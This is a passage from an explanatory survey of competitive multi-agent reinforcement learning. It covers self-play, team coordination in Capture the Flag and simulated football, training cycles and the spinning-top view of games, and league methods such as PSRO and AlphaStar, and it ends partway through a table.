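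Haarnoja and colleagues tested agents against six fixed opponents. Agents that had trained against their own past versions did slightly better than agents that had trained against those same six all along. This is probably because copies of the learner stay close to the right strength, as Pollack and Blair argued for backgammon. Haarnoja and colleagues drew opponents from only the earliest quarter of the saved versions, because drawing from all of them made training unstable and the final agents worse.

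The robots also reacted to their opponents. In all ten trials with an opponent standing by the ball, the robot first moved between the ball and its own goal. When the opponent stood elsewhere, the robot went straight to the ball. Self-play probably contributed most to this behavior, since the robots had learned to score against an opponent on the floor.

Moving from simulation to real robots depended on other measures. The simulator varied the friction of the floor, delayed the sensor readings and shoved the robots at random. When training left out these disturbances, the real robots fell every step or two. A penalty on knee strain kept the gears from breaking. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts in simulation and 58 per cent on the real pitch. The robot also relied on cameras around the pitch to locate the ball and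 both players.

### Drones with nets

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used competition to train simulated drones. Three drones carrying nets chase a fourth, which learns to escape. Each side trains half the time against the other's latest version and half against older ones, facing the most difficult opponents most often. The comparison below isolates the effect of the opponents unusually well. It shows how often differently trained pursuers caught two evaders, one that followed a fixed rule for flying away and one trained with the full method.

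| How the pursuers trained | Rule-based evader caught | Learned evader caught |
|---|---|---|
| against the rule-based evader | 65% | 4% |
| against the latest learned evader only | 69% | 23% |
| against latest and past evaders, choosing velocities | 59% | 18% |
| against latest and past evaders, choosing thrust and rotation | 88% | 88% |

The last group had an advantage against the learned evader because the two had trained together. Without that advantage, it still caught the rule-based evader more often than the pursuers that had trained only against it. This repeats the result from robot football. But the pursuers needed direct control over thrust and rotation as well as varied opponents, since those that could choose only a velocity did poorly on both tests.

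Shaped rewards also helped the drones. Pursuers lost points for being far from the evader, and all the drones lost points for crashing. Evaders learned to stay close to the walls, where pursuers tended not to follow, so Gavin and Bronz penalised evaders for leaving a central zone. The drones received one another's exact positions, which a real interceptor would have to estimate in flight.

### From winning a game to reusable skills

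In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to extract separate skills from competition, because a policy that can only play its own game is of limited use. They split each agent into two networks. One receives the state of the game and chooses one of five or six numbered skills every ten steps. The other receives only the state of the agent's own body and the skill number, and moves the joints.

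Both networks receive rewards from the game. The movement network receives an additional reward when a third network can predict the skill's number from the body's state, which encourages the skills to look different. After training, a person can choose the skills instead, using a few keys.

A simulated humanoid that learned to box acquired skills for walking, guarding and punching. Some useful movements appeared only when one skill followed another, such as a lean backwards that stored momentum for a harder punch. Five people, including two of the study's authors, then used skills from boxing and ant sumo to steer through mazes and push a cube in a different simulator from the one used for training. On average, they succeeded in at least 84 per cent of attempts at each task.

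Rho and colleagues used no recorded human movement, whereas earlier simulated boxers and fencers learned their basic movements from recordings before they competed. But Rho's boxers received rewards throughout training for facing and approaching their opponent. The researchers measured the variety of the agents' skills by having an AI model describe videos of them. For the ant and the humanoid, they found about twice as much variety as with the best rival method. The rival methods rewarded agents for behaving in distinguishable ways and gave them no game to win. The comparison is therefore evidence that a game helps, but it cannot separate the benefit of an improving opponent from that of a clear goal. The researchers expect the skills to be limited by what a game demands, so a boxer is unlikely to learn to handle small objects.

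## Can competition between teams produce teamwork?

A simulated boxer that wins has earned the reward through its own moves, but in a team game every player on the winning side may get the same reward, even one that stood still or got in the way. The learning algorithm then has to work out how much each player contributed, a problem known as credit assignment.

Suppose guarding the base raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. If the team plays $n$ games with a guard and $n$ without, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two win rates by about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The team needs about 5,000 games of each kind before the benefit is twice as large as that shift, and by then the team-mate's behaviour will also have changed.

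*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem with team rewards. If one player becomes competent before its partner, the partner's experiments mostly interfere with the better player and reduce the team's reward, so the partner may learn to do very little.

Competition between teams can discourage players from leaving the work to a teammate. One good player may be enough to beat a weak team, but as opponents improve, a team with an idle member starts to lose. Helping then brings more reward than before, though the players still have to learn how to help.

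### Learning to capture a flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) tested whether competition between teams can produce teamwork, using a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play Capture the Flag for five minutes. A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag from their base to its own team's base while its own team's flag is there. Players can "tag" opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. If both members of a team attack, they may therefore hold the opponents' flag but be unable to score because their own is missing.

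Each agent sees what a human player would see, though only at 84 by 84 pixels, and 15 times a second it chooses one of 540 combinations of moves. It cannot communicate with its team-mate. Each game takes place either in a newly generated indoor maze or on one of about a thousand hilly landscapes, so an agent cannot simply memorise a route.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each game, they picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength. If the first agent is expected to beat another with probability $p$, the other's chance of selection is proportional to

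$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

If the first agent would beat another five times out of six, that other agent is about one-seventh as likely to be picked as an equally skilled one. The four agents then split into teams at random, so teammates change from game to game.

To ease the credit problem, each agent also had its own internal rewards. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a team-mate score. Each agent had its own weight for each kind of event, initially set partly at random, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise the weighted total.

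Population-based training then adjusted the weights. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) had introduced this method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a general way to tune neural networks' settings while they learn. In Capture the Flag, the algorithm periodically compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network, internal rewards and settings, some of which the algorithm then raised or lowered by 20 per cent. Internal rewards that led to more wins therefore spread through the population. Early on, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

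The agent has two recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step. The fast one updates at every step, while the slow one initially updates every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The slow network predicts the fast one's internal state, and training penalises large departures from the prediction, which encourages consistent sequences of actions. A separate memory stores earlier experiences. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories formed there.

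### What each part contributed

Training lasted about 450,000 games per agent, or more than four years of continuous play. Agents that trained against copies of themselves and were rewarded only for the final result learned nothing useful. With Quake's standard points as an extra reward, they improved but levelled off below strong human players. Agents trained with the full design passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong players after about 180,000.

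The steps are easier to compare in a test without opponents, where two copies of the same agent had to fetch as many flags as possible from mazes they had not seen.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with memory at two speeds | 37 |
| Full design, trained only on fetching flags | 44 |

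Every addition helped, but the first step both introduced varied team-mates and opponents and allowed population-based training to tune the learning settings. The experiment therefore can't show how much the changing team-mates mattered.

The last row complicates the claim that competition produces teamwork. Agents that had never faced an opponent fetched more flags together than agents trained in the full game. Their better performance is unsurprising, since they were rewarded for exactly this task, but it means that players can learn to coordinate in a maze without rivals. Competition is more likely to matter for skills needed only against opponents, such as deciding who stays behind to defend.

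### Playing with and against people

Forty people who had played first-person games before took part in five tournaments of eight players each. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games on new indoor maps. People and agents were mixed at random as team-mates and opponents. Nobody knew which players were agents, and the people could not talk to one another.

In *Capture the Flag*, two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won 5 per cent of their games against two agents. In a survey reported by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. That rating is encouraging, but people may also think well of any partner that helps them win, and players were not allowed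 to talk, which is how human team-mates usually coordinate.

The tournament's Elo ratings don't measure teamwork, because Jaderberg and colleagues calculated a team's strength by adding its members' ratings. Two players who complement each other therefore have the same predicted chance of winning as an equally rated pair who work badly together. To detect teamwork, one would have to check whether some pairs consistently win more often than their summed ratings predict.

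Practice helped people a great deal when the map stayed the same. Two professional games testers, who were allowed to talk, played a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on, and after six hours they won consistently. They had mapped the routes the agents used most and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. The agents' networks no longer changed, so the agents could not learn from one game to the next to counter this. On random maps, the testers won 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent after twelve hours of practice.

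### Was it just faster reactions?

On average, the agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, compared with 559 for humans. The agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts, and humans in 48 per cent. Humans were better at tagging distant opponents, partly because they saw a sharper picture.

When the researchers cancelled some of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often against scripted bots than people did. In a stricter control, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. If this delay adds to the earlier reaction time, the total is about 525 milliseconds, close to the human figure. Strong human players won 21 per cent of games against these agents, intermediate players 12 per cent and the testers 30 per cent. The delayed agents made about as many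 tags as people but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Reflexes therefore explain only part of the agents' advantage, and the rest could come from navigation as well as teamwork.

### Following, camping and defending

To find out what the agents were doing, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second pieces. They described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a team-mate was visible or the player was in the enemy base. A neural network compressed each piece into a short row of numbers, and a statistical method sorted these rows into 32 groups, which the researchers then named. They did not have to define behaviours such as "defending" in advance, although the choice of facts limited what the method could find.

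Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a team-mate became very common midway through and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for conceding a capture grew. People behaved most like agents that had trained for 200,000 games, around the time when the agents overtook strong human players. All the recordings of agents came from games against scripted bots, so the frequencies may differ in games between agents.

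Following a team-mate can be cooperative, since a player close behind a flag carrier can tag pursuers or pick up the flag if the carrier drops it. But an agent that doesn't yet know its way around could also follow because a team-mate with a purpose tends to lead it to flags and bases. Two players in the same place also leave the rest of the map uncovered. According to the 2019 account, following faded as the agents learned to play in a more complementary way, which suggests that it was at best an early form of cooperation.

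A direct test of whether an agent is escorting its team-mates would compare how often it follows one that is carrying a flag with how often it follows one that is wandering around. An escort should follow the flag carrier more often, whereas an agent with a simple habit of staying close would follow both about equally. The overall frequency of following is not enough to tell these two behaviours apart.

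### From chasing the ball to passing it

Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test in a 2019 study of simulated football. Each player was a two-armed sphere that could accelerate, turn and jump. For every two-against-two match, the researchers drew four players at random from a population of 32. The players received small rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the goal, but none for passing. Population-based training tuned the weights of these rewards, and the weight for moving towards the ball soon fell.

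At first, both players on a team chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common, though the total number of passes hardly changed. The researchers then placed a player with the ball behind two opponents, with a team-mate on either the left or the right. Over 100 trials for each side, an early version of the player completed no passes with the team-mate on one side and 31 on the other, while opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. The final version completed 76 and 56, with 24 and 27 interceptions, and chose its direction based on where the team-mate stood.

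They also measured how much a player's choices depended on its team-mate. They took a moment from a game, replaced the team-mate's position in the player's input with other possible positions, and calculated how much the player's action probabilities changed. The team-mate's influence grew during training. This measure is better evidence of cooperation than seeing two players move together, because a player that ignores its team-mate would score zero on it.

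Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, repeated the exercise with humanoid bodies that have 56 controllable joint movements. The players first imitated recordings of human footballers, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two. The measure of division of labour was the share of time in which exactly one member of a team was within two metres of the ball. This share fell during the first 24 hours of match training, while the players learned to run and get up, but rose above 85 per cent over six weeks of training.

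Liu and colleagues credit this to the pressure to win, since the rewards did not directly encourage players to spread out or pass. When they added rewards for kicking towards a team-mate and covering more of the pitch, the players became weaker overall. The ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly, perhaps because the extra rewards conflicted with scoring. The best players' teamwork was still limited. In a situation designed to favour a pass, the player kicked the ball to its team-mate's side 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would give 50 per cent.

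Neither football study included teams that trained against fixed opponents, so the results show that players can learn teamwork from winning and losing, but not that they need opponents that keep improving to do so.

### More hiders, more boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* presents the extra boxes that larger teams locked (25 per cent more for two hiders, 36 for three) as evidence that hiders divide the work, but hiders that ignore one another could produce similar numbers. Suppose a lone hider manages to lock a share $f$ of the boxes, and each member of a team does the same, choosing its boxes independently. A team of $k$ hiders then locks a share of

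$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If $f$ is 73 per cent, a pair locks 27 per cent more than a lone hider and a team of three locks 34 per cent more, which is very close to the real figures. Counting how often two hiders head for the same box would show whether they avoid duplicating work, so the observation that hiders often bring separate boxes to the building site is stronger evidence of teamwork than the totals.

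Hide-and-seek did not need a population of agents or tuned internal rewards. Assigning credit is easier in this game because agents receive a reward at every step after the preparation time, and the critic receives information about the whole arena during training.

### Playing with strangers

Players that train together may rely on habits that only they share. Suppose two team-mates reach a junction, and the one in front always goes left while the other goes right. Two copies of the same agent will always split up. But if a newcomer goes right when it is in front, the agent behind it will go right too, and nobody will cover the left. Both habits work equally well, so winning against other teams gives an agent no reason to learn the newcomer's.

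The Capture the Flag agents had some protection against this because each agent's team-mates changed and were never exact copies of itself. However, population-based training keeps replacing weaker agents with modified copies of stronger ones, so many of the 30 may have been closely related. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method.

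Their tournament did include real strangers, and the agents evidently remained useful alongside people. It is less clear whether they adapted to their partners, because an agent that ignored its human team-mate and captured flags alone would still have helped the team win. Comparing each agent's results with a human partner and with a partner that stands still would give a first indication. One could then replace the human with a recording of the same person's moves from another game. If the agent did just as well with the recording, it probably wasn't responding much to its partner.

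The football results give more reason for caution. In the 2019 study, players whose policy had a memory did worse against outside opponents than players without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the memory led them to overfit to the behaviour of their own population. Players could also overfit to their team-mates. In the humanoid study, each team was two copies of one player, so players never had to adjust to a different partner. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations, so this could be tested directly by pairing a player from one population with an equally strong player from another and seeing whether they still pass to each other and take turns going for the ball.

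## Why does competitive training go round in circles?

Competitive training can fail even when an agent doesn't overfit to familiar opponents. The agent may beat one new opponent after another and end up where it started.

The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent always plays rock, and self-play trains it to beat a copy of itself. It learns to play paper, but then the copy plays paper too, so the agent learns scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but the fourth version is identical to the first, so further training repeats the loop.

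Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail even for neural networks, which change gradually instead of jumping between strategies as a player does in rock-paper-scissors. In the paper's "disc game", each agent is a point on a disc and beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. An agent that trains against a copy of itself therefore moves gradually clockwise and eventually returns to where it began. Leibo and colleagues describe this kind of sequence as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

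### Splitting a game into two parts

Most games reward general skill and also contain some strategies that counter one another. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use a way of separating the two in a table of results, and the 2019 paper extends it to games between neural networks. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the payoff to agent $v$ against agent $w$. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. (Chess becomes symmetric if each pair plays twice and swaps colours.) The payoff then splits into

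$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

Here $f(v)$ is the average payoff of $v$ against all the agents, which serves as a measure of its skill. The cyclic part is what remains of the payoff between two agents after subtracting their difference in skill. For each agent it averages to zero over all opponents, so an agent that gains from it against some opponents must lose from it against others.

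*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that a table of results can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part in only one way. It also gives the number of independent values in each part. Ten agents have 45 pairings, and the transitive part can account for only nine independent values, which leaves 36 for the cyclic part. A single rating per agent can therefore leave out a lot, except in a game of pure skill, where the cyclic part is zero.

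Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have skills of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and payoffs run from −1 (always loses) to 1 (always wins). A cyclic term $c$ favours A against B, B against C, and C against A. Adding $c$ to the difference in skill gives payoffs of $0.2 + c$ for A against B, $0.2 + c$ for B against C, and $c - 0.4$ for C against A.

| Match | Payoff if c = 0.5 | Payoff if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
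| B against C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With $c = 0.5$, C beats A even though C is the weakest on average. A learner that starts as C and always switches to the best response becomes B, then A, then C again. With $c = 0.3$, the learner stops at A because nothing beats A. The loop exists only when $c$ exceeds 0.4, the gap in skill between A and C.

The average payoffs are the same in both columns, so only the individual matches show whether there is a loop. Adding the payoffs from the three matches cancels the skills and leaves $3c$, which is 1.5 in the first column and 0.9 in the second.

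### A loop among Go programs

The 2018 paper gives a real example of a cycle in Go. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent.

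On the scale from −1 to 1, these results are payoffs of 0.4, 1 and 0.2. They add up to 1.6, so the cyclic term $c$ is a third of that, about 0.53. The skills are 0.20 for the policy version, 0.07 for the value version and −0.27 for Zen. The cyclic term is therefore larger than the gap of 0.47 between the best and the worst.

Elo ratings calculated from the results of eight Go programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three matches. They gave the policy version a 59 per cent chance of beating the value version, and the value version a 58 per cent chance of beating Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two more numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results, and the extended ratings predicted all three winners correctly. The loop shows that strong programs can counter one another in a game of great skill, but it does not show that training would move around the loop,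 because these programs were not successive versions from one training run.

### A cyclic part without a loop

A large cyclic part does not show that training will circle, since the case with $c = 0.3$ has a substantial cyclic part and no loop. The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale used for the results. Suppose A beats B in 90 per cent of games, B beats C in 90 per cent, and A beats C in 98.8 per cent, exactly as Elo's formula predicts. As payoffs, these results are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.976, and the calculation above gives a cyclic part of 0.21, only because A cannot win more than 100 per cent of its games. If the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds instead, the cyclic part disappears.

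*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive but not additive, meaning that better players beat worse ones, but the differences between ratings don't add up in the way Elo's formula requires. If so, some of the split's cyclic component is only a poor fit between the results and the formula. To show that agents can go round in circles, researchers need to find a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

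### Do games look like spinning tops?

Loops may also be more common at some levels of skill than at others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy can be pictured as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents how many strategies at that level counter one another. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both ends, since few strategies beat or lose to nearly everything. On this view, a learner is most likely to circle in the middle of its training, and loops matter less as it approaches the best play.

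Part of the argument is a proof that many games contain very long loops. In Go, the two players can each fill their own half of the board and use the order of their stones to signal which strategy they are following. Each player then checks a shared table and resigns if it is supposed to lose to that opponent. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant loop, Go has a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody plays like this, and the proof doesn't show that a learner would ever enter such a loop.

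To see the shape itself, Czarnecki and colleagues measured nine games:

- tic-tac-toe, and a reversed version in which making a line loses
- Connect Four
- Hex on a 3 by 3 board
- Go and the wall-building game Quoridor, each on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards
- StarCraft II.

For every game except StarCraft II, the researchers made 2,000 players from standard search programs. The programs searched different distances ahead, and some were designed to lose. Each pair played twice, taking turns to go first. Removing duplicates left around 1,000 players per game.

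They then sorted the players into groups by calculating a Nash equilibrium for the whole table, putting every player it uses into the first group, and repeating the process with the remaining players. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies fall into one group because the equilibrium uses each a third of the time. In a game of pure skill, every player gets its own group. A large group therefore indicates many strategies that counter one another. The researchers also counted the three-player loops each player belonged to. In all nine games, the groups were largest at middling skill.

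### What the spinning tops cannot show

The samples were tiny compared with the games. Tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. Results from Go on a 3 by 3 board may be weak evidence about the full game. Czarnecki and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling is not uniform. They treated every player as deterministic, although the best strategy in a loop such as rock-paper-scissors can be to randomise.

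Uneven sampling could produce much of the spinning-top shape. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers created an artificial game by giving each strategy a random skill level and adding random noise to each pairing. The noise was as large for strong strategies as for average ones, yet the game still looked like a spinning top. Most of the strategies had middling skill, so the noise could form the most loops among them. A narrow tip may therefore mean only that the sample contains few strong strategies.

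The StarCraft II result has a different problem, which is that the lower half of its top reflects how the agents trained and may not be a feature of the game. The result comes from 900 agents that DeepMind had trained for its AlphaStar program. None of them tried to lose, so we would expect a cone with a wide base. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose because all the later ones had trained to beat them.

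The best evidence that loops shrink near the top comes from tic-tac-toe, where the researchers could calculate without sampling the minimum loop length their signalling proof guarantees when players must look a certain number of moves ahead. This minimum fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. The result supports the claim for one small game, though real loops can be longer than the minimum.

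Studies of human games don't need the artificial players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the shape in human games from several years and more than one online platform, with the widest part at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But these studies may have the same sampling problem, because strong players are rare among people as well.

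Some games don't fit the pattern. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The groups keep growing as skill rises in this game, because a strong player has to switch unpredictably between more and more ways of dividing the troops. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that such games were made for studying game theory, whereas people prefer games in which practice helps them win. The claim therefore covers only a selected set of games, and a new training environment such as hide-and-seek may not belong to it.

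If the claim holds for Go and chess, it may help explain why AlphaZero succeeded by playing only its latest version. Its search made even an early network play reasonably well, so training could start at a higher level of skill, where there would be fewer loops. Learners that start with less skill may need a larger set of opponents, which is the idea behind leagues.

### Forgetting, disengagement and truces

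The loop in rock-paper-scissors is part of the game because every move loses to another. A learner can also go in circles by forgetting skills, even when the game would allow it to keep them all. Suppose hiders lock the ramps so reliably that seekers stop trying to use them. Hiders can then save preparation time by leaving the ramps unlocked, so they may stop locking them. Ramps become useful to the seekers again, and both teams relearn what they once knew. The hiders could have kept locking the ramps, but they had no reason to while the seekers weren't using them.

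Competitive training can also fail when one side becomes so strong that the other loses whatever it does, and neither gets useful feedback. Researchers who study coevolution, in which competing populations evolve together, call this disengagement. Seekers outside a sealed fort had this difficulty. Under Elo's formula, gaining 10 rating points raises the chance of beating an equal opponent by about 1.4 percentage points, but it raises the chance of beating an opponent 800 points stronger or weaker by less than 0.06 points. Balduzzi and colleagues make this argument about opponents that are much too weak, and because the formula is symmetrical, it also applies to opponents that are much too strong.

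In Pollack and Blair's "mediocre stable states", by contrast, the two sides are evenly matched and have stopped challenging each other, and this may last until training ends.

Except in the lopsided case, the training score may not show the failure, for the same reason that reward was a poor measure of progress in hide-and-seek.

### Playing the ancestors

Researchers can tell progress from a cycle by making each new generation play saved copies of all the earlier ones. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed this kind of comparison for coevolution in 1995. The table shows hypothetical results for five generations that improve steadily and for five that cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Each cell lists the results against generation 1, generation 2 and so on.

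| New generation | Steady progress | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | win | win |
| 3 | win, win | loss, win |
| 4 | win, win, win | draw, loss, win |
| 5 | win, win, win, win | win, draw, loss, win |

The last result in every row is a win over the previous generation, so telling progress from a cycle requires matches against older opponents.

A run can also circle and improve at the same time. Suppose agents go round the same loop, with a cyclic term of 0.5, while their skill rises by 0.1 per generation. Generation 3 loses to generation 1 because it plays scissors against rock, and its skill lead of 0.2 is too small to make up for that. Generation 9 also plays scissors, but its lead of 0.8 is enough to beat generation 1. Agents in such a run lose to some recent ancestors but beat all the distant ones. Their strategies repeat while they get better at carrying them out, as Leibo and colleagues'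 distinction between strategy and implementation would suggest.

An agent that never loses to its earlier versions may still be part of a cycle that has not yet returned to its start. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. The agent may also share a weakness with its earlier versions. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries beat networks that had trained against many past opponents, because none of those opponents had lain on the ground as the adversaries did. If the agents settled into a mediocre truce, the late generations would all draw with one another, just as they would under perfect play. Adding opponents from a separate training run would help with both the shared weakness and the truce.

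### Did the hide-and-seek agents circle?

Hide-and-seek is not symmetric, since hiders and seekers have different tasks, but the test is easy to adapt. Researchers would let the hiders from each stage of training play the seekers from every stage. With copies saved at 20 stages, there would be 400 pairings. Each pairing would need about 400 games to tell a 55 per cent win rate from an even match, so the whole test would take about 160,000 games, less than 0.04 per cent of the 458 million it took to reach surf defence.

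*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes no such matches or Elo ratings for its agents in its main results or its accompanying experiments on the phases. Baker and colleagues used the policies saved from each phase for the five tests outside the game, but those tests cannot show whether a phase 6 hider would beat a phase 3 seeker.

The descriptions of the phases suggest that the hiders' skills accumulated. In the last phase, the hiders lock the ramps and boxes and still build a fort, so they should hold out against the seekers of every earlier phase.

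It is less clear which skills the seekers kept. Once hiders lock every ramp, seekers can no longer carry one to a fort, and they may lose that skill. If late seekers did badly against hiders that leave the ramps unlocked, hiders could benefit from no longer locking them, and the game might return to an earlier phase. Baker and colleagues describe no such return, but a loop through all six phases could take hundreds of millions of games.

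## How do leagues and exploiter agents keep training from circling?

The simplest way to keep the seekers from forgetting how to use ramps is to save some of the old hiders and make the seekers play against them now and then. Researchers have developed several versions of this method that differ mainly in how they choose the old opponents.

### From a hall of fame to a table of results

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew, who worked on coevolution in the 1990s, called such a collection a hall of fame. They saved the best individual of each generation and tested new individuals against a sample of the saved ones and against current rivals. This takes some storage and some extra games, and old opponents aren't always worth playing. Bansal and colleagues' humanoid wrestlers did worse when their opponents were drawn from all of training than when they were drawn from the most recent half.

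In fictitious self-play, each new version is a best response to an even mixture of all the earlier ones, and in a two-player zero-sum game the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a collection for rock-paper-scissors starts with a single rock, so the best response is paper. The collection is then half rock and half paper, and paper is still the best response. If the learner switches moves whenever two are equally good, the first 18 versions are seven rocks, five papers and six scissors. The newest version still cycles through the three moves, but the collection is getting close to the equilibrium of one third each.

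The final strategy is therefore the whole mixture, so the designers have to keep all the versions or train another network to imitate their average. The guarantee also holds only if each version comes close to a true best response, which reinforcement learning does not ensure. An even mixture also gives little weight to new discoveries. After 1,000 versions, a newly saved opponent with a dangerous trick appears in only one game in a thousand.

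Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The algorithm starts with one random policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the saved policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how much weight each saved policy should get.
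3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

Older methods differ only in step 2. The kind of self-play that circles in rock-paper-scissors puts all the weight on the latest opponent. Fictitious play weights all opponents equally, and double oracle takes its weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors, after which the table gives the exact equilibrium.

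In a larger game, the algorithm may have to add every possible strategy before it reaches an equilibrium. The table also grows quickly. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, and one trained only against an equilibrium may play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every saved policy a minimum weight. They also built a more efficient version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, though it only approximates the full algorithm. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation required, as the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) indicate.

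### Playing the opponents that still win

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind used a simpler rule in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They point out that fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. In their prioritised version, agent $A$ meets a saved opponent $B$ with probability

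$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])},$$

where the sum runs over all the saved opponents and $f$ is a function that the designers choose. With $f(x) = (1-x)^2$, opponents that the agent rarely beats come up most often. Suppose there are three opponents, and the agent beats them in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of games. The values of $f$ are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. Dividing each value by this total gives the shares in the third column.

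| Agent's win rate | Even mixture | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The rule matters most when one rare strategy defeats an otherwise strong agent. For example, an agent might beat each of 99 saved opponents in nine games out of ten but never beat the 100th. In an even mixture, the 100th opponent accounts for 1 per cent of the games, so losing to it barely lowers the agent's overall win rate. With $f(x) = (1-x)^2$, that opponent accounts for about half of the games.

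The method requires the training system to keep measuring win rates against every saved opponent. It can also waste games on opponents that are far too strong to learn from. For agents that are struggling, Vinyals and colleagues switch to $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength, much like the matchmaking in Capture the Flag.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues built this rule into AlphaStar, their program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies while seeing only part of the map. Each chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. A plan that beats one army may lose badly to another, so the game has many cycles.

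An agent that has learned to fight with ground units can also get stuck in a local optimum. Aircraft might be better, but its first clumsy attempts to build and fly them will lose games. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft effectively. The DeepMind team therefore first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players. In later training, the team penalised agents for departing too far from this human style of play and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game.

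After the imitation stage, twelve agents trained in a league, each in one of three roles. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as extra opponents.

| Role | Number | Opponents | After the league saves a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% players it has forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters | carries on |
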